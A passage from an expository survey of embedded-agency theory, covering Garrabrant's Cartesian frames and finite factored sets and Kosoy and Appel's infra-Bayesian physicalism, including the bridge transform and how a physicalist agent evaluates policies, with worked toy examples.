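| **Say "not prime" without thinking** | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| **Waste energy, say "prime"** | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| **Waste energy, say "not prime"** | wrong, hot | right, hot |

At this level of detail, the computer can't observe whether the number is prime. To do so, it would need an option that matches "say 'prime' without thinking" for primes and "say 'not prime' without thinking" for other numbers. That option would give a right answer and a cool computer in both columns, but no row does. If we ignore heat, the six rows reduce to four, which cover every combination of right and wrong answers. The computer can then observe whether the number is prime.

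Moving to a coarser description can make a fact observable, and any fact that was already observable stays so if the coarser description still includes it. Control doesn't change with the level of detail. If both descriptions include a fact, the agent controls it in both or in neither.

The result is a problem for agents that are part of the world they describe. A computer that works out an answer is in a different physical state from one that always gives the same answer, even when their answers agree. If the description of each world included which option the agent had taken, no two rows would match anywhere, and an agent with at least two options could observe only trivial facts. In this theory, such an agent can observe more than that only if the description leaves out some of its inner workings.

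### Time as a sequence of frames

In most of Garrabrant's examples, the agent makes a single choice. *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the final post in the sequence, gives an example with several moves. Yosef and Zoe choose a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third, and each sees the earlier digits. Yosef has eight options, because he chooses the first digit and one of four rules for the third (always 0, always 1, copy Zoe's digit, or reverse it). Zoe has four options, because she can use the same kinds of rules to respond to Yosef's first digit.

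Yosef can't observe Zoe's digit under the ordinary definition. An observable fact has to be the same throughout a column, but in the column where Zoe copies his first digit, her digit is 0 or 1 depending on what he does. Yet he can use her digit when he chooses the third digit.

Garrabrant resolves this by externalizing Yosef's first choice. The environment now fixes the first two digits, so the frame has four columns. The remaining agent is Yosef from the second move onwards, who can observe Zoe's digit. This agent has sixteen options, twice as many as before, because it needs a response to each of the four possible pairs of digits. In the original frame, some of these options would have been identical, because Yosef's first digit already ruled out half of the pairs.

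We can take worlds to be complete histories and group together those that agree up to a given moment. As time passes, the groups split into smaller ones. For each moment, Garrabrant externalizes whatever part of the agent's choice affects which group the actual world is in. This gives a sequence of subagents, each representing the agent from a given moment on. Garrabrant proves that along this sequence the agent can only lose controllable sets and gain observable ones. He compares time to a ritual in which an agent gives up some control in return for being able to base its choices on more facts.

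The theorem fits ordinary experience, but whoever describes the situation chooses the groupings. The definitions start from a sequence of moments that someone has supplied, whereas Garrabrant had wanted to derive time from the matrix. In a comment below the post, he wrote that he had "only really touched the surface". He suggested looking instead at which facts an agent could settle while observing which other facts, and at how much more it could settle without observing less, or observe without settling less. He thought this trade-off "looks a lot like time".

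He also wondered whether the observations an agent gains by waiting are the same kind as those it gains from a coarser description. A reader gave some evidence that they are not. Externalizing rearranges the matrix but keeps the same set of worlds, so it can't turn the detailed frame for the prime-number computer into the coarse one, which contains fewer worlds.

### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant soon replaced frames with a different starting point. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he said he had become dissatisfied with the function that assigns a world to each pair of options. A frame pairs every option for the agent with every option for the environment, which assumes that either can change while the other stays fixed. The two matrices for Newcomb's problem differ in whether the prediction can vary independently of the choice. Garrabrant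 wanted to explain such independence instead of assuming it.

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) starts with a set and asks how it can be written as a product. A partition divides a set into parts, as the question "is it raining?" divides possible worlds into rainy and dry ones. A factorization is a collection of such questions, called factors. Each factor has at least two possible answers, and every combination of answers, one per factor, picks out exactly one element of the set.

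The four umbrella worlds ur, us, nr and ns have four factorizations. One consists of the single question "which world is it?". The other three each use two of these questions:

- Does the agent have an umbrella?
- Is it raining?
- Does the umbrella match the weather?

The answers to any two of these determine the answer to the third. A set with a prime number of elements has only the single-question factorization, but a set of six elements has 61 factorizations and a set of twelve has 13,638,241. Garrabrant was surprised to find the sequence of these counts missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and he had it added in April 2021.

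Time comes from the factors that a fact depends on. The **history** of a variable X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine X. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, and

$$X \text{ is before } Y \iff H(X) \subseteq H(Y)$$

If the factors are the umbrella and the weather, the history of the weather is just the weather. The history of the match contains both factors, so the weather comes before the match. If the factors are the weather and the match, the umbrella comes after both. The order therefore depends on the choice of factorization, which Garrabrant hopes to infer from data. Suppose it rains with probability 0.3 and the agent independently carries an umbrella with probability 0.6. The umbrella then matches the weather with probability 0.6 when it rains and 0.4 when it doesn't. Of the three pairs of variables, only the umbrella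 and the weather are independent, which favours treating them as the factors and the match as derived from them.

This method fails if both probabilities are exactly one half, because each pair of variables is then independent, so independence doesn't distinguish one pair from another. To avoid relying on such coincidences, the theory considers all the probability distributions in which the factors are independent. Garrabrant proves that two variables are independent in every such distribution exactly when they are orthogonal. The theorem also covers independence given some further fact, if the definition of history is suitably extended. For example, if two coins are separate factors and we learn that they landed the same way up, we can infer either coin's result from the other's. The history of either coin, given that fact, therefore contains both factors.

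The forecast shows what this adds to Cartesian frames. Without a forecast, the umbrella and the weather are separate factors, and neither comes before the other. With a forecast, there are three factors: the weather, what the agent would do in rain and what it would do in sunshine. Each of their eight combinations leads to one of the four worlds. Whether the agent actually has an umbrella depends on all three factors, so the weather comes before the umbrella. This order follows from the factors, though the factors themselves still have to be supplied or inferred. "Before" here means an order of dependence, and the definition doesn't measure duration.

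### What happened to the agent

A factored set has no agent. If it has two factors and each element corresponds to a possible world, it contains the same information as a Cartesian frame, except for which factor is the agent and which is the environment.

An agent's choices can still appear as a variable. Garrabrant told Filan that C is a subagent of D if, once we know D, learning C reveals nothing more about the parts of the world we care about. For instance, if a team affects the world only through its official decisions, learning about its internal discussions adds nothing once we know those decisions. Observation also has a counterpart, in which a choice counts as observing rain if it can't affect whether it rains and, when there is no rain, can't affect anything that matters. In the example with three factors, what the agent would do in rain meets this condition.

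These definitions apply to any variables, including ones that nobody would call agents. Garrabrant acknowledged that the definition of a subagent even stays true if C and the world swap places. He saw some benefit in not having to decide what counts as an agent, but said he felt "a little more confused" about how to define one than before. He had liked to think of agency as a kind of time travel in which the future affects the past through the agent's predictions, but a theory of real time left less room for that idea. He suggested instead that agents might be places where several notions of time disagree, which he called a vague hope.

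Agents had still motivated the new theory. A Go player chooses a move by predicting what will follow, and what follows depends on the move. If we treat the prediction and the outcome as one variable, we get a causal loop, which Pearl's diagrams don't allow. Garrabrant proposed treating the prediction as a coarser version of the outcome. A variable's history contains the history of anything it determines, so a coarser version never comes later than a finer one. The prediction can then come before the move and the full outcome after it. Filan objected that predictions can be wrong, in which case they are not simply coarser versions of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but argued that a theory that handles such exact relationships is still useful for simplified models.

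### Later work on factored spaces

Garrabrant had already moved on from frames when Kosoy and Appel published physicalism later in 2021. Research on factored sets has since turned mainly to probability and causation. In *Factored Space Models* (2024), Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues present the theory as an alternative to causal diagrams for cases where some variables determine others exactly, as the energies of gas particles determine the gas's temperature.

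They show the difficulty with a list of measurements, its average, and a noisy reading of the average. Once we know either the measurements or their average, the other adds no information about the reading. The rules for reading independence off a causal diagram would then imply that the reading is unrelated to both, which is false, so no diagram of these variables can represent all the facts about their independence. Factored spaces don't obey the rule that leads to this false conclusion. The same paper also shows how to turn any causal diagram into a factored space in which one variable comes strictly before another, in Garrabrant's sense, exactly when the first is an ancestor of the second in the diagram.

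The original theorems needed finite sets. *Countably Factored Spaces*, posted under the name Diffractor, extended the definitions to infinitely many factors. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) then proved a version of the main theorem for general probability spaces. The proof takes extra work because the fact we learn, such as the exact value of a continuous measurement, may have probability zero. Mayer therefore lets the history vary with the outcome and defines it for all outcomes at once. Mayer also uses the theory to infer the direction of causation in a toy example. These papers give factored sets firmer foundations, but they don't address what an agent is.

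### Frames and physical boundaries

Garrabrant (2022), in *Boundaries vs Frames*, returned to that question in response to Andrew Critch, who had proposed "boundaries" as a basic concept for describing living things and social systems. In Garrabrant's terms, a boundary divides the world's objects into those inside and those outside, while a frame divides the possible states of the world into two independent factors. Every boundary gives a frame whose factors are the state of everything inside and the state of everything outside, but not every frame comes from a boundary. If the world consists of two cells that can each be black or white, "the colour of the first cell" and "whether the cells match" are a valid pair of factors, but no cell or group of cells corresponds to the second. Garrabrant prefers frames because genes, memes and algorithms don't consist of a fixed set of atoms. He also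 allows for thick boundaries, such as a membrane that belongs to both sides, where the inside and the outside are independent only once we know the state of the boundary. Critch replied that "boundary" should also cover divisions that don't follow physical objects, such as social boundaries, and Garrabrant agreed, so this part of their difference was mostly about words. Finite factored sets had largely been an attempt to find the one true factorization underlying the world, but by then Garrabrant no longer thought that things would be so simple.

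## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: finding the agent's program inside a physical hypothesis

A Cartesian frame starts from a list of the agent's options, which someone has to supply. Kosoy and Appel start from a description of the universe that mentions no agent and look for the places where the universe runs the agent's program. They were reacting to four faults they saw in agents with a fixed boundary, all of which come from describing the world in terms of one agent's actions and observations.

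### Four complaints about the fixed boundary

Physicists state their theories in terms of objects such as quantum fields. A robot behind a fixed boundary needs to predict what its own camera will record, so it has to add a bridge rule to such a theory. The rule translates the state of the physical world into what the robot observes and does. Kosoy told Filan that the translation from fields to camera images is "something monstrous", and she and Appel think it probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do.

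This undermines the reason for using a simplicity prior. The prior favours short hypotheses because the world seems to follow simple laws, but with a bridge rule attached, the true hypothesis is long. The robot also initially finds it about as plausible that it is a clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot, because the two bridge rules have descriptions of about the same length.

Learning to act can be much slower than learning to predict, so a long bridge rule can matter even if its effect on prediction is small. For an ideal Bayesian, a bridge rule of a few thousand bits leads to only a few thousand bits' worth of bad predictions, which a robot with a camera would soon get through. But suppose an agent gets a reward only when it enters the right binary password, and can keep trying. Each extra digit adds one bit to the true hypothesis and doubles the number of passwords to try,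 from about a thousand for ten digits to about a million for twenty.

The second complaint is that a fixed boundary gives the agent's senses an importance they don't have in physics. Suppose someone throws a towel over the robot's camera and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels go black, after which the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, doubles. The robot already describes the world in terms of pixels, so it can state this exception briefly. Describing the same event in terms of fields would take very long, because a camera is a complicated object with no special place in physics. If the exception adds ten bits, the hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing the robot sees before the towel lands can lower that ratio. There are many other exceptions of similar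 length, and together they can leave the robot unsure what will happen when a towel covers its camera.

An agent with a fixed boundary also can't reason about its origins. When a theory explains how we came to exist, we count that in its favour and rely on the theory elsewhere. For example, evolution explains where we came from, and it also predicts that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. The agent takes its existence as given, so it has no reason to favour a theory that predicts its existence.

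Finally, such an agent gives too much weight to hypotheses in which someone is simulating it. A simulator can store the agent's inputs in a form that is easy to describe, so these hypotheses can have much shorter bridge rules than the true hypothesis.

Kosoy told Filan that the benefit of physicalism is similar to having a better prior. She thinks many other puzzles about agents inside their worlds, such as how an agent should reason about building a smarter successor, can at first be studied without physicalism.

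### Beliefs as sets of contributions

Physicalism represents beliefs with sets of probability distributions, as in the example of the farmer and the hail, but with a small generalization. A **contribution** on a finite set X gives each element a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to at most 1:

$$\theta : X \to [0, \infty), \qquad \sum_{x \in X} \theta(x) \le 1$$

A probability distribution is a contribution whose total is 1. We get a smaller total when we rule out some outcomes and delete their weight without scaling up the rest. If a forecast gives rain 0.3 and sun 0.7, and we rule out sun, the remaining contribution gives rain 0.3 and sun 0.

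A belief is a non-empty set Θ of contributions that is closed (it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members), convex (it contains every weighted average of its members), and downward closed (if it contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one). Kosoy and Appel call such a set a homogeneous ultracontribution, or a homogeneous ultradistribution if at least one member has a total of 1. They write □ᶜX for the collection of all ultracontributions on X, and □X for the ultradistributions.

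The agent judges a loss function f by its worst case:

$$\Theta(f) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{x \in X} \theta(x) f(x)$$

If the farmer leaves the crop worth 100 in the field, Θ(f) is 60, the expected loss at the highest hail probability in the set. Including the smaller contributions doesn't change this, because a smaller contribution can't give a larger expected loss when losses are never negative. If the farmer knew nothing about the weather, Θ would contain every contribution on the set {hail, no hail}, and Θ(f) would be 100.

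### Computational universes and physical states

An agent can be ignorant of mathematics as well as physics. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent could be certain which mathematical description picks out its universe and still be unsure of most of what follows from it. Ordinary Bayesian theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because a Bayesian agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

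Physicalism limits the mathematics to the outputs of programs. Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe assigns an output to every program in R, and Γ is the set of all such assignments:

$$\Gamma = \Sigma^R$$

For example, suppose one program computes whether the thousandth digit of π is even (output 0) or odd (output 1), and another does the same for the two-thousandth digit. Then Γ has four elements: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one is correct, but an agent that hasn't done the calculations doesn't know which.

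Some programs run forever without giving an output, but each computational universe still assigns them one. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm, because no agent will ever get evidence about an output that never arrives.

The other half of a hypothesis is a finite set Φ of physical states. Each state is a complete history of the universe, at whatever level of detail the hypothesis uses. One hypothesis might describe tennis balls and people, and another might describe atoms. A **physicalist hypothesis** is a pair (Φ, Θ), where

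$$\Theta \in \Box(\Gamma \times \Phi)$$

This is a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the physical state, and its most important part is the link between the two. Suppose a computer is about to display the answer for the thousandth digit. The agent knows neither the program's output nor what the screen will show, but it can be sure the two will match. Its hypothesis then allows "output 0, screen shows 0" and "output 1, screen shows 1", and excludes the other two combinations.

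Filan asked how much work it takes to specify which physical events go with which programs. Kosoy replied that nobody has to specify this by hand. The agent starts with a simplicity prior that allows any link between events and programs, or none, and relies on evidence to favour the right ones. She suggested building the prior from programs that can consult an oracle, whose answers would supply the Knightian uncertainty. In 2021, she and Appel left the exact definition of this prior to future work.

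### The bridge transform

The **bridge transform** derives from a hypothesis which facts about computations the physical state reveals. It represents these facts as a set α of computational universes, namely those that the physical state leaves open. With the two programs for digits of π, α could be any of the following, among others:

| α | What the physical state reveals |
|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing |
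| {00, 01} | The first program outputs 0 |
| {00, 11} | The two outputs are the same |
| {00} | Both programs output 0 |

If α is {00, 01}, the universe runs the first program but not the second. If α is {00, 11}, the universe contains the fact that the two programs have the same output, but it doesn't contain either output. So the bridge transform is only roughly a list of the programs that the universe runs.

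The transform turns a belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state, into a belief about triples (y, α, x). Let elΓ be the set of pairs (y, α) in which y is a member of α. By definition, a contribution θ on these triples belongs to the bridge transform Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

$$\operatorname{supp} \theta \subseteq \mathrm{el}\Gamma \times \Phi$$

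$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma \times \Phi}\; \chi_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma \times \Phi}\; (s \times \mathrm{id}_{2^\Gamma \times \Phi})_*\, \theta \in \Theta \quad \text{for every } s : \Gamma \to \Gamma$$

The support of θ, written supp θ, is the set of triples to which θ gives positive weight. The upper condition therefore requires y to be in α for every such triple, which means that the physical state never rules out the actual outputs.

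The lower condition tests whether α leaves open too much. The function s replaces each computational universe with another one, or with itself. For each possible s, the test has four steps:

1. In every triple, replace y with s(y), and leave α and x as they are.
2. Delete the weight of every triple in which s(y) is not in α.
3. Drop α, which leaves weights on pairs of a computational universe and a physical state.
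4. Check that the result is a member of Θ.

We may change the outputs of programs freely as long as we preserve what can be inferred about them from the physical state. Suppose α leaves both y and y′ open when the physical state is x. Then replacing y with y′ should give something the original hypothesis also allows. If it doesn't, the physical world depends on the difference between y and y′, so α should not have left both open.

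Kosoy and Appel offer this as an interpretation of the definition, but say they justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the bridge transform to an agent in a quantum world, notes that allowing every function s "doesn't feel fully principled as of now". Γ consists of separate outputs for separate programs, but s can ignore this structure. For example, it can exchange 00 with 11 while leaving 01 and 10 unchanged. The results about quantum mechanics mainly need functions that can turn any computational universe into any other, so they might still hold under a narrower definition.

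### A program and a lamp

The smallest interesting case has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and two physical states, in which a lamp is green or red. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, but it knows how the colour of the lamp depends on it:

| | Green | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities if the output is 0** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Probabilities if the output is 1** | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
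| **Overlap (the smaller number in each column)** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.8 - 0.3| + |0.2 - 0.7|\right) = 0.5$$

This always equals 1 minus the overlap. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability the bridge transform allows for "the universe does not run this program" is 1 − d, which is 0.5 here.

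To see that 0.5 is possible, suppose the output is 0 and divide the weight as follows:

| Output | α | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1}: the lamp doesn't reveal the output | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 | {0}: the lamp reveals the output | 0.5 | 0 |

Only four functions s need to be checked. Two of them leave the output at 0, which gives 0.8 for green and 0.2 for red, as in the hypothesis. The other two change the output to 1. They delete the lower row, because 1 is not in {0}, and leave 0.3 for green and 0.2 for red. What remains is smaller than the distribution for output 1, so it also belongs to Θ.

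No contribution can have more than 0.5 unrevealed weight. The function that sends both outputs to 1 moves all the unrevealed green weight to output 1, where the hypothesis allows green at most 0.3. The function that sends both outputs to 0 moves all the unrevealed red weight to output 0, where the hypothesis allows red at most 0.2. These two limits add up to 0.5. The argument in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism: proofs part I* uses the same functions for any pair of distributions.

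This lamp behaves as if it ignored the program half the time and displayed the output exactly the other half, with green for 0 and red for 1. When ignoring the program, it would come up green with probability 0.6. The overall probability of green is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8 for output 0 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for output 1. A lamp that ignored the program more than half the time couldn't produce these probabilities.

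If the two distributions are identical, the distance is 0, and the hypothesis allows that the universe does not run the program, since the program's output makes no difference to the lamp. If the distributions are disjoint, so that the lamp is always green for 0 and always red for 1, the distance is 1 and the universe certainly runs the program. In every case, the bridge transform sets only an upper limit on the probability that the program does not run. It never rules out that the program runs, because a closer look at the universe could reveal further computations.

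The bridge transform takes account of probabilities as well as logical compatibility, which makes it better suited to noisy machines than a simpler definition would be. The simpler definition would count a program as run only if the physical state logically settles its output. In the example, either colour is compatible with either output, so it would never count the program as run.

"Run" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. The universe runs a program if the physical world depends on the program's output, whatever the mechanism. If a printer reliably prints the thousandth digit of π in a book, the universe counts as running the program for that digit, even if the printer copied it from another book. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the underlying view, computationalism, as the view that a thing exists if the universe contains the right computation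 "in any way".

### Locating the agent by its code

For each history h, running the agent's own program G on h is one of the computations in R. (If there are more than two actions, several programs can each compute one bit of the choice.) The bridge transform can therefore determine whether a universe runs G on h. If the universe does, some copy of the agent experiences h.

Kosoy explained this to Filan with the example of an agent that may see a red room and, if it does, raises its left or right hand. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent compares the case where G outputs "left" when its input is a red room with the case where G outputs "right". Suppose the hypothesis describes a robot in a red room whose arms obey G. The physical world then differs between the two cases, so the universe runs G on "red room" and the agent should expect to see one.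 If the hypothesis describes a universe with only green rooms, the physical world is the same in both cases, so the hypothesis doesn't predict that the agent will see a red room.

This replaces the bridge rule, which has to identify certain atoms as the agent's camera and others as its arm. The physicalist agent starts from its own source code, which is the same whichever hypothesis is true, and looks for the computation wherever it occurs. It knows it is a robot running G, so it doesn't have to consider whether it might be a clump of dust.

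An agent that sees a red room also learns something about which hypothesis is true. It chooses its whole policy in advance, so strictly it doesn't discard the hypothesis with only green rooms. But what it chooses to do in red rooms has no consequences under that hypothesis, so only hypotheses that contain a red room affect that choice.

The other complaints are also much weaker against physicalism. A physicalist hypothesis in which physics changes when the camera goes black has to describe that event in physical terms. The shortest way is to refer to the agent's own program running on a black image, which adds roughly the length of the agent's source code to the hypothesis. This is a large penalty for a sophisticated agent, but it protects an agent with a very short program much less. The agent's existence is no longer an axiom, since a hypothesis can describe a universe that never runs G.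 Theories like evolution, which make it likely that the universe runs G, therefore have more influence on what the agent chooses. Hypotheses in which someone is simulating the agent remain possible, but they no longer gain a huge advantage from a shorter bridge rule.

This argument depends on the true hypothesis being short, which nobody has proved. A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rule, but it still has to describe how the physical state varies with the output of G. If the shortest description of that link had to identify the robot's circuits atom by atom, it would be about as complex as the bridge rule it replaced. Kosoy and Appel expect physicalist agents to learn faster than agents with bridge rules, but they had not proved this as of 2021, and a proof would need the simplicity prior that they left undefined.

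AIXI could not simply learn to be a physicalist, even though its prior contains every computable environment. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, physicalism is equivalent to an unusual prior over ordinary environments. That prior refers to the agent's source code, which AIXI lacks because it is uncomputable. A computable agent has source code, but Kosoy and Appel argue that if it is highly intelligent, by a measure based on the simplicity prior, its code must be long. Such an agent would therefore give physicalism a very low initial weight and need a great deal of data to adopt it.

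Kosoy was less categorical in the interview with Filan. She suggested that an agent that can experiment with an external computer might find a short program there that does the same thing as its own code, and use it to formulate physicalism. She thought such an agent might become a physicalist on its own, though starting as one would still have advantages.

### Why a single probability distribution is not enough

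The bridge transform needs Knightian uncertainty about the outputs of programs. Suppose an agent instead has a single probability distribution, in which the program is equally likely to output 0 or 1 and the lamp is green half the time whatever the output. Each of the four combinations of output and colour then has probability 0.25.

The lamp has nothing to do with the program, so the universe should not count as running it. But one of the tests uses the function that sends both outputs to 1. If the lamp never reveals the output, this function moves all the weight to output 1 and gives "output 1, green" a weight of 0.5. The hypothesis allows only 0.25, so the contribution fails the test. A contribution with a total of 1 can pass the tests only if the output is revealed in every case. In this sense, the universe counts as running a program that has no effect on anything. Contributions with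 smaller totals can still leave the output open, but the transform no longer separates programs that matter physically from those that don't.

The test fails because a single distribution already assigns specific probabilities to the output. Any change to the output changes the distribution, so the definition counts the output as revealed by physics. With Knightian uncertainty, the hypothesis contains one distribution in which the output is certainly 0 and another in which it is certainly 1, and the lamp behaves the same way in both. We can then change the output without leaving the hypothesis.

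A single distribution also distorts the agent's view of its own options. To consider an action, the agent keeps only the contributions that give no weight to the alternatives. Suppose it gives probability 0.9 to going left and 0.1 to going right, and either choice has a loss of 10. When it considers going right, the remaining contributions have a total weight of at most 0.1, so the expected loss is 1. The same calculation gives 9 for going left. Going right looks better only because the agent thought it unlikely. If the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its action, its belief includes a distribution in which it certainly goes right and another in which it certainly goes left, so both options correctly have an expected loss of 10.

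This also means that a program whose output the agent already knows always counts as run. For example, every universe counts as running a program that adds 2 and 2. This is awkward because physicalism is supposed to describe the universe objectively, yet what a universe computes seems to depend on what the agent knows.

Kosoy and Appel raise this objection and give a partial answer. The agent is part of the physical universe, so once it has learned a fact, the universe contains that fact in the agent's memory. Another agent who knows that the first is a rational physicalist should agree that the universe contains any fact the first one learns. They don't claim this settles the matter, and Kosoy hopes for a theorem showing that physicalist agents in the same universe must come to agree. The answer works better for what an agent has learned than for what its designers built into its hypotheses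 without evidence.

### Refining and mixing hypotheses

The definition of the bridge transform rests mainly on its mathematical properties. The most basic one is that the transform adds information about α without changing anything else. If we take the bridge transform of a hypothesis and then ignore α, we get back exactly the original hypothesis.

**Refinement** means making a hypothesis more informative. If we remove some of a hypothesis's contributions, its bridge transform narrows or stays the same. Describing the physical states in more detail can also rule out possibilities, but it never brings back ones that the coarser description ruled out. Suppose the circuit behind the lamp has a memory cell that always stores the program's output. A hypothesis that includes only the lamp allows a probability of up to 0.5 that the universe doesn't run the program. If the hypothesis also includes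 the memory cell, that probability must be zero, because the two outputs then always lead to different physical states.

A finer description reveals nothing new about the program if the fine state depends on the program only through the coarse state. For instance, each lamp might have a random scratch whose position depends only on the lamp's colour. Adding the scratch to the description doesn't change the conclusions about the program.

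The agent can also leave out any program whose output follows from the outputs of others. For example, if one program always outputs the opposite of another, the agent can apply the bridge transform without the first and work out its output afterwards.

The transform is **idempotent**. If we treat the revealed facts α as the physical state and apply the transform again, we get the same facts, apart from the allowance that further programs may always be running. So α preserves everything the physical state revealed about computations.

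Mixing hypotheses requires more care because it can destroy information. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1. Under one hypothesis, the screen always shows the program's output, and under another, it always shows the opposite. The universe certainly runs the program under either hypothesis, because anyone who knew which one was true could work out the output from the screen.

If we average the two hypotheses with equal weight and forget which one each case came from, the mixture allows the screen to show 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever the program's output is. The screen then gives no information about the output, so the mixture allows the universe not to run the program at all. Mixing can lose information in this way but never creates it, so the average of the two bridge transforms is always at least as informative as the bridge transform of the average.

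No information is lost if the physical states show which hypothesis they belong to, for example if the screen has a blue frame under one hypothesis and a black frame under the other. Different physicalist hypotheses may use entirely different sets of physical states, so Kosoy and Appel treat those sets as separate. If hypothesis Θᵢ has prior probability ζ(i), the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, drops the physical states and then takes the average:

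$$\mathrm{Br}(\zeta \ltimes \Theta) = \sum_i \zeta(i)\, \mathrm{pr}_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma}\, \mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i)$$

Here pr_{elΓ} means keeping only y and α. The order of the steps matters because an agent that mixed the screen hypotheses first would lose track of a program that the universe must run under both.

Finally, small changes to a hypothesis lead to small changes in its bridge transform, but only if all the sets are finite. Suppose the physical state is the position of a pointer on a continuous scale. The pointer is at 0 if the program outputs 0 and at 1/n if it outputs 1. However large n is, the two positions differ, so the universe certainly runs the program. In the limit they coincide, and the hypothesis allows the universe not to run it. Kosoy and Appel expected a weaker form of continuity to hold in infinite cases. But as this example shows, an arbitrarily small physical difference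 can determine whether a program counts as run, even if no instrument could detect it.

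## How a physicalist agent chooses, and when it agrees with an agent that has a boundary

A physicalist agent uses the bridge transform to determine which programs the universe runs under each hypothesis, including the agent's own program G. To choose a policy, the agent also needs a way to work out what would follow from each one, and a loss function to compare the results.

### "What if I followed this policy?"

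After the bridge transform, the agent's belief is a set of contributions on pairs (y, α), where y is a computational universe and α represents what the physical state reveals about it. G^y(h) is the action that the agent's program G outputs on history h according to y. To consider a policy π, the agent keeps only the contributions that put all their weight on pairs compatible with π. This combines its belief with the statement "my program outputs what π prescribes", without requiring anything in the world to intervene on its action.

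The simplest definition of "compatible" requires G to match π on every history:

$$C^{\pi}_{\text{naive}} = \{(y,\alpha) : G^{y}(h) = \pi(h) \text{ for every } h\}$$

Kosoy and Appel reject this version because it makes the agent responsible for runs of its program on false memories. Suppose a robot has to fetch fuel for a village from a depot in the north or the south. It first carries out two free tests, each of which names a depot. It gives equal probability to two hypotheses:

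- **Honest tests:** The fuel is in the north, and both tests say "north". Going south has a loss of 10.
- **Forged record:** The fuel is in the south, and both tests say "south". But a prankster elsewhere runs the robot's program once, directly on the false history "test, north, test, north". If the program answers "go north", he cuts off the village, at a loss of 30.

The expected losses for the robot's two possible responses to a pair of "north" results are:

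| Response to two "north" results | Naive version | Fair version |
|---|---|---|
| **Go north** | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 = 15 |
| **Go south** | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 |

Under the naive version, the robot goes south after two tests with the result "north". More tests wouldn't help, because a prankster can forge a longer record too. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent can't rely on its memory, so it can never learn anything with certainty.

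In Kosoy and Appel's "fair" version, the program's answer on the forged record doesn't depend on the robot's policy. The robot has Knightian uncertainty about that answer and assumes the worst, whatever it plans to do. The prankster then adds the same 15 to both options, and the robot goes north.

The fair version requires G to match π only on a set of histories H^{yα}, which are the agent's real memories. A history h belongs to this set if it meets two conditions:

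1. The universe ran G at every earlier step in h, and G chose the action that h records. In symbols, if h contains an earlier history g followed by action a, then G^{y′}(g) = a for every y′ in α.
2. Everything the agent's computer reports in h is true according to y.

$$C^{\pi}_{\text{fair}} = \{(y,\alpha) : G^{y}(h) = \pi(h) \text{ for every } h \in H^{y\alpha}\}$$

The prankster's record fails condition 1 because he never ran the program on "test, north", so the universe never computed what the robot would do next. The robot also isn't responsible for a run on memories of something it would never have done.

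The continuity here is logical rather than physical. Kosoy explained to Filan that sleep or anaesthesia doesn't break it, as long as the sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped. It also doesn't matter where the universe ran each step. If the prankster ran the program through the whole record one step at a time, every step would be real by this definition, and the robot would be responsible for the final answer. The fair version would then recommend going south, as the naive version does, so it protects the agent from false memories but not from complete simulations.

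Condition 2 concerns an external computer on which Kosoy and Appel let the agent run other programs. Suppose the agent asks whether the thousandth digit of π is even, and the computer reports that it is when the digit is odd. The agent isn't responsible for what it does after such a report. If it had to plan for false reports too, it couldn't treat any report as settling a question.

Kosoy and Appel call the fair definition tentative. Their one result in its favour in 2021 was that the compatible pairs depend only on what π does in situations it could reach. They had not yet proved any regret bounds for the definition. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still lists an uncorrupted memory among the assumptions needed for learning and formal guarantees.

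This brings back a kind of dividing line, between the runs of G that the agent controls and the runs it treats as part of the world. Each hypothesis determines where the line falls by specifying which computations the universe runs, so the line isn't fixed in advance.

### Why loss depends on computations

An agent with a fixed boundary usually has a loss that depends on its own actions and observations. Such a loss can't easily represent someone who cares about a stranger's suffering even when they don't see it. A physicalist agent could instead have a loss that depends on the physical state, but each hypothesis describes physical states in its own terms. For example, the best hypothesis for an agent that wants paperclips may describe quantum fields without specifying which configurations of those fields are paperclips.

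One could require every hypothesis to include a translation from its own terms into those of the agent's goals. Kosoy and Appel point out that this would be another bridge rule, with the same faults as the old one. With little added complexity, a hypothesis could include a rule that the fine-structure constant doubles if all paperclips are red, just as the hypotheses of an agent with a boundary can include a rule that physics changes when its camera goes black. Simulators could also gain an advantage by storing their simulated paperclips in a form that is easy to translate.

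They therefore make loss a function of the pair (y, α):

$$L : \mathrm{el}\Gamma \to \mathbb{R}$$

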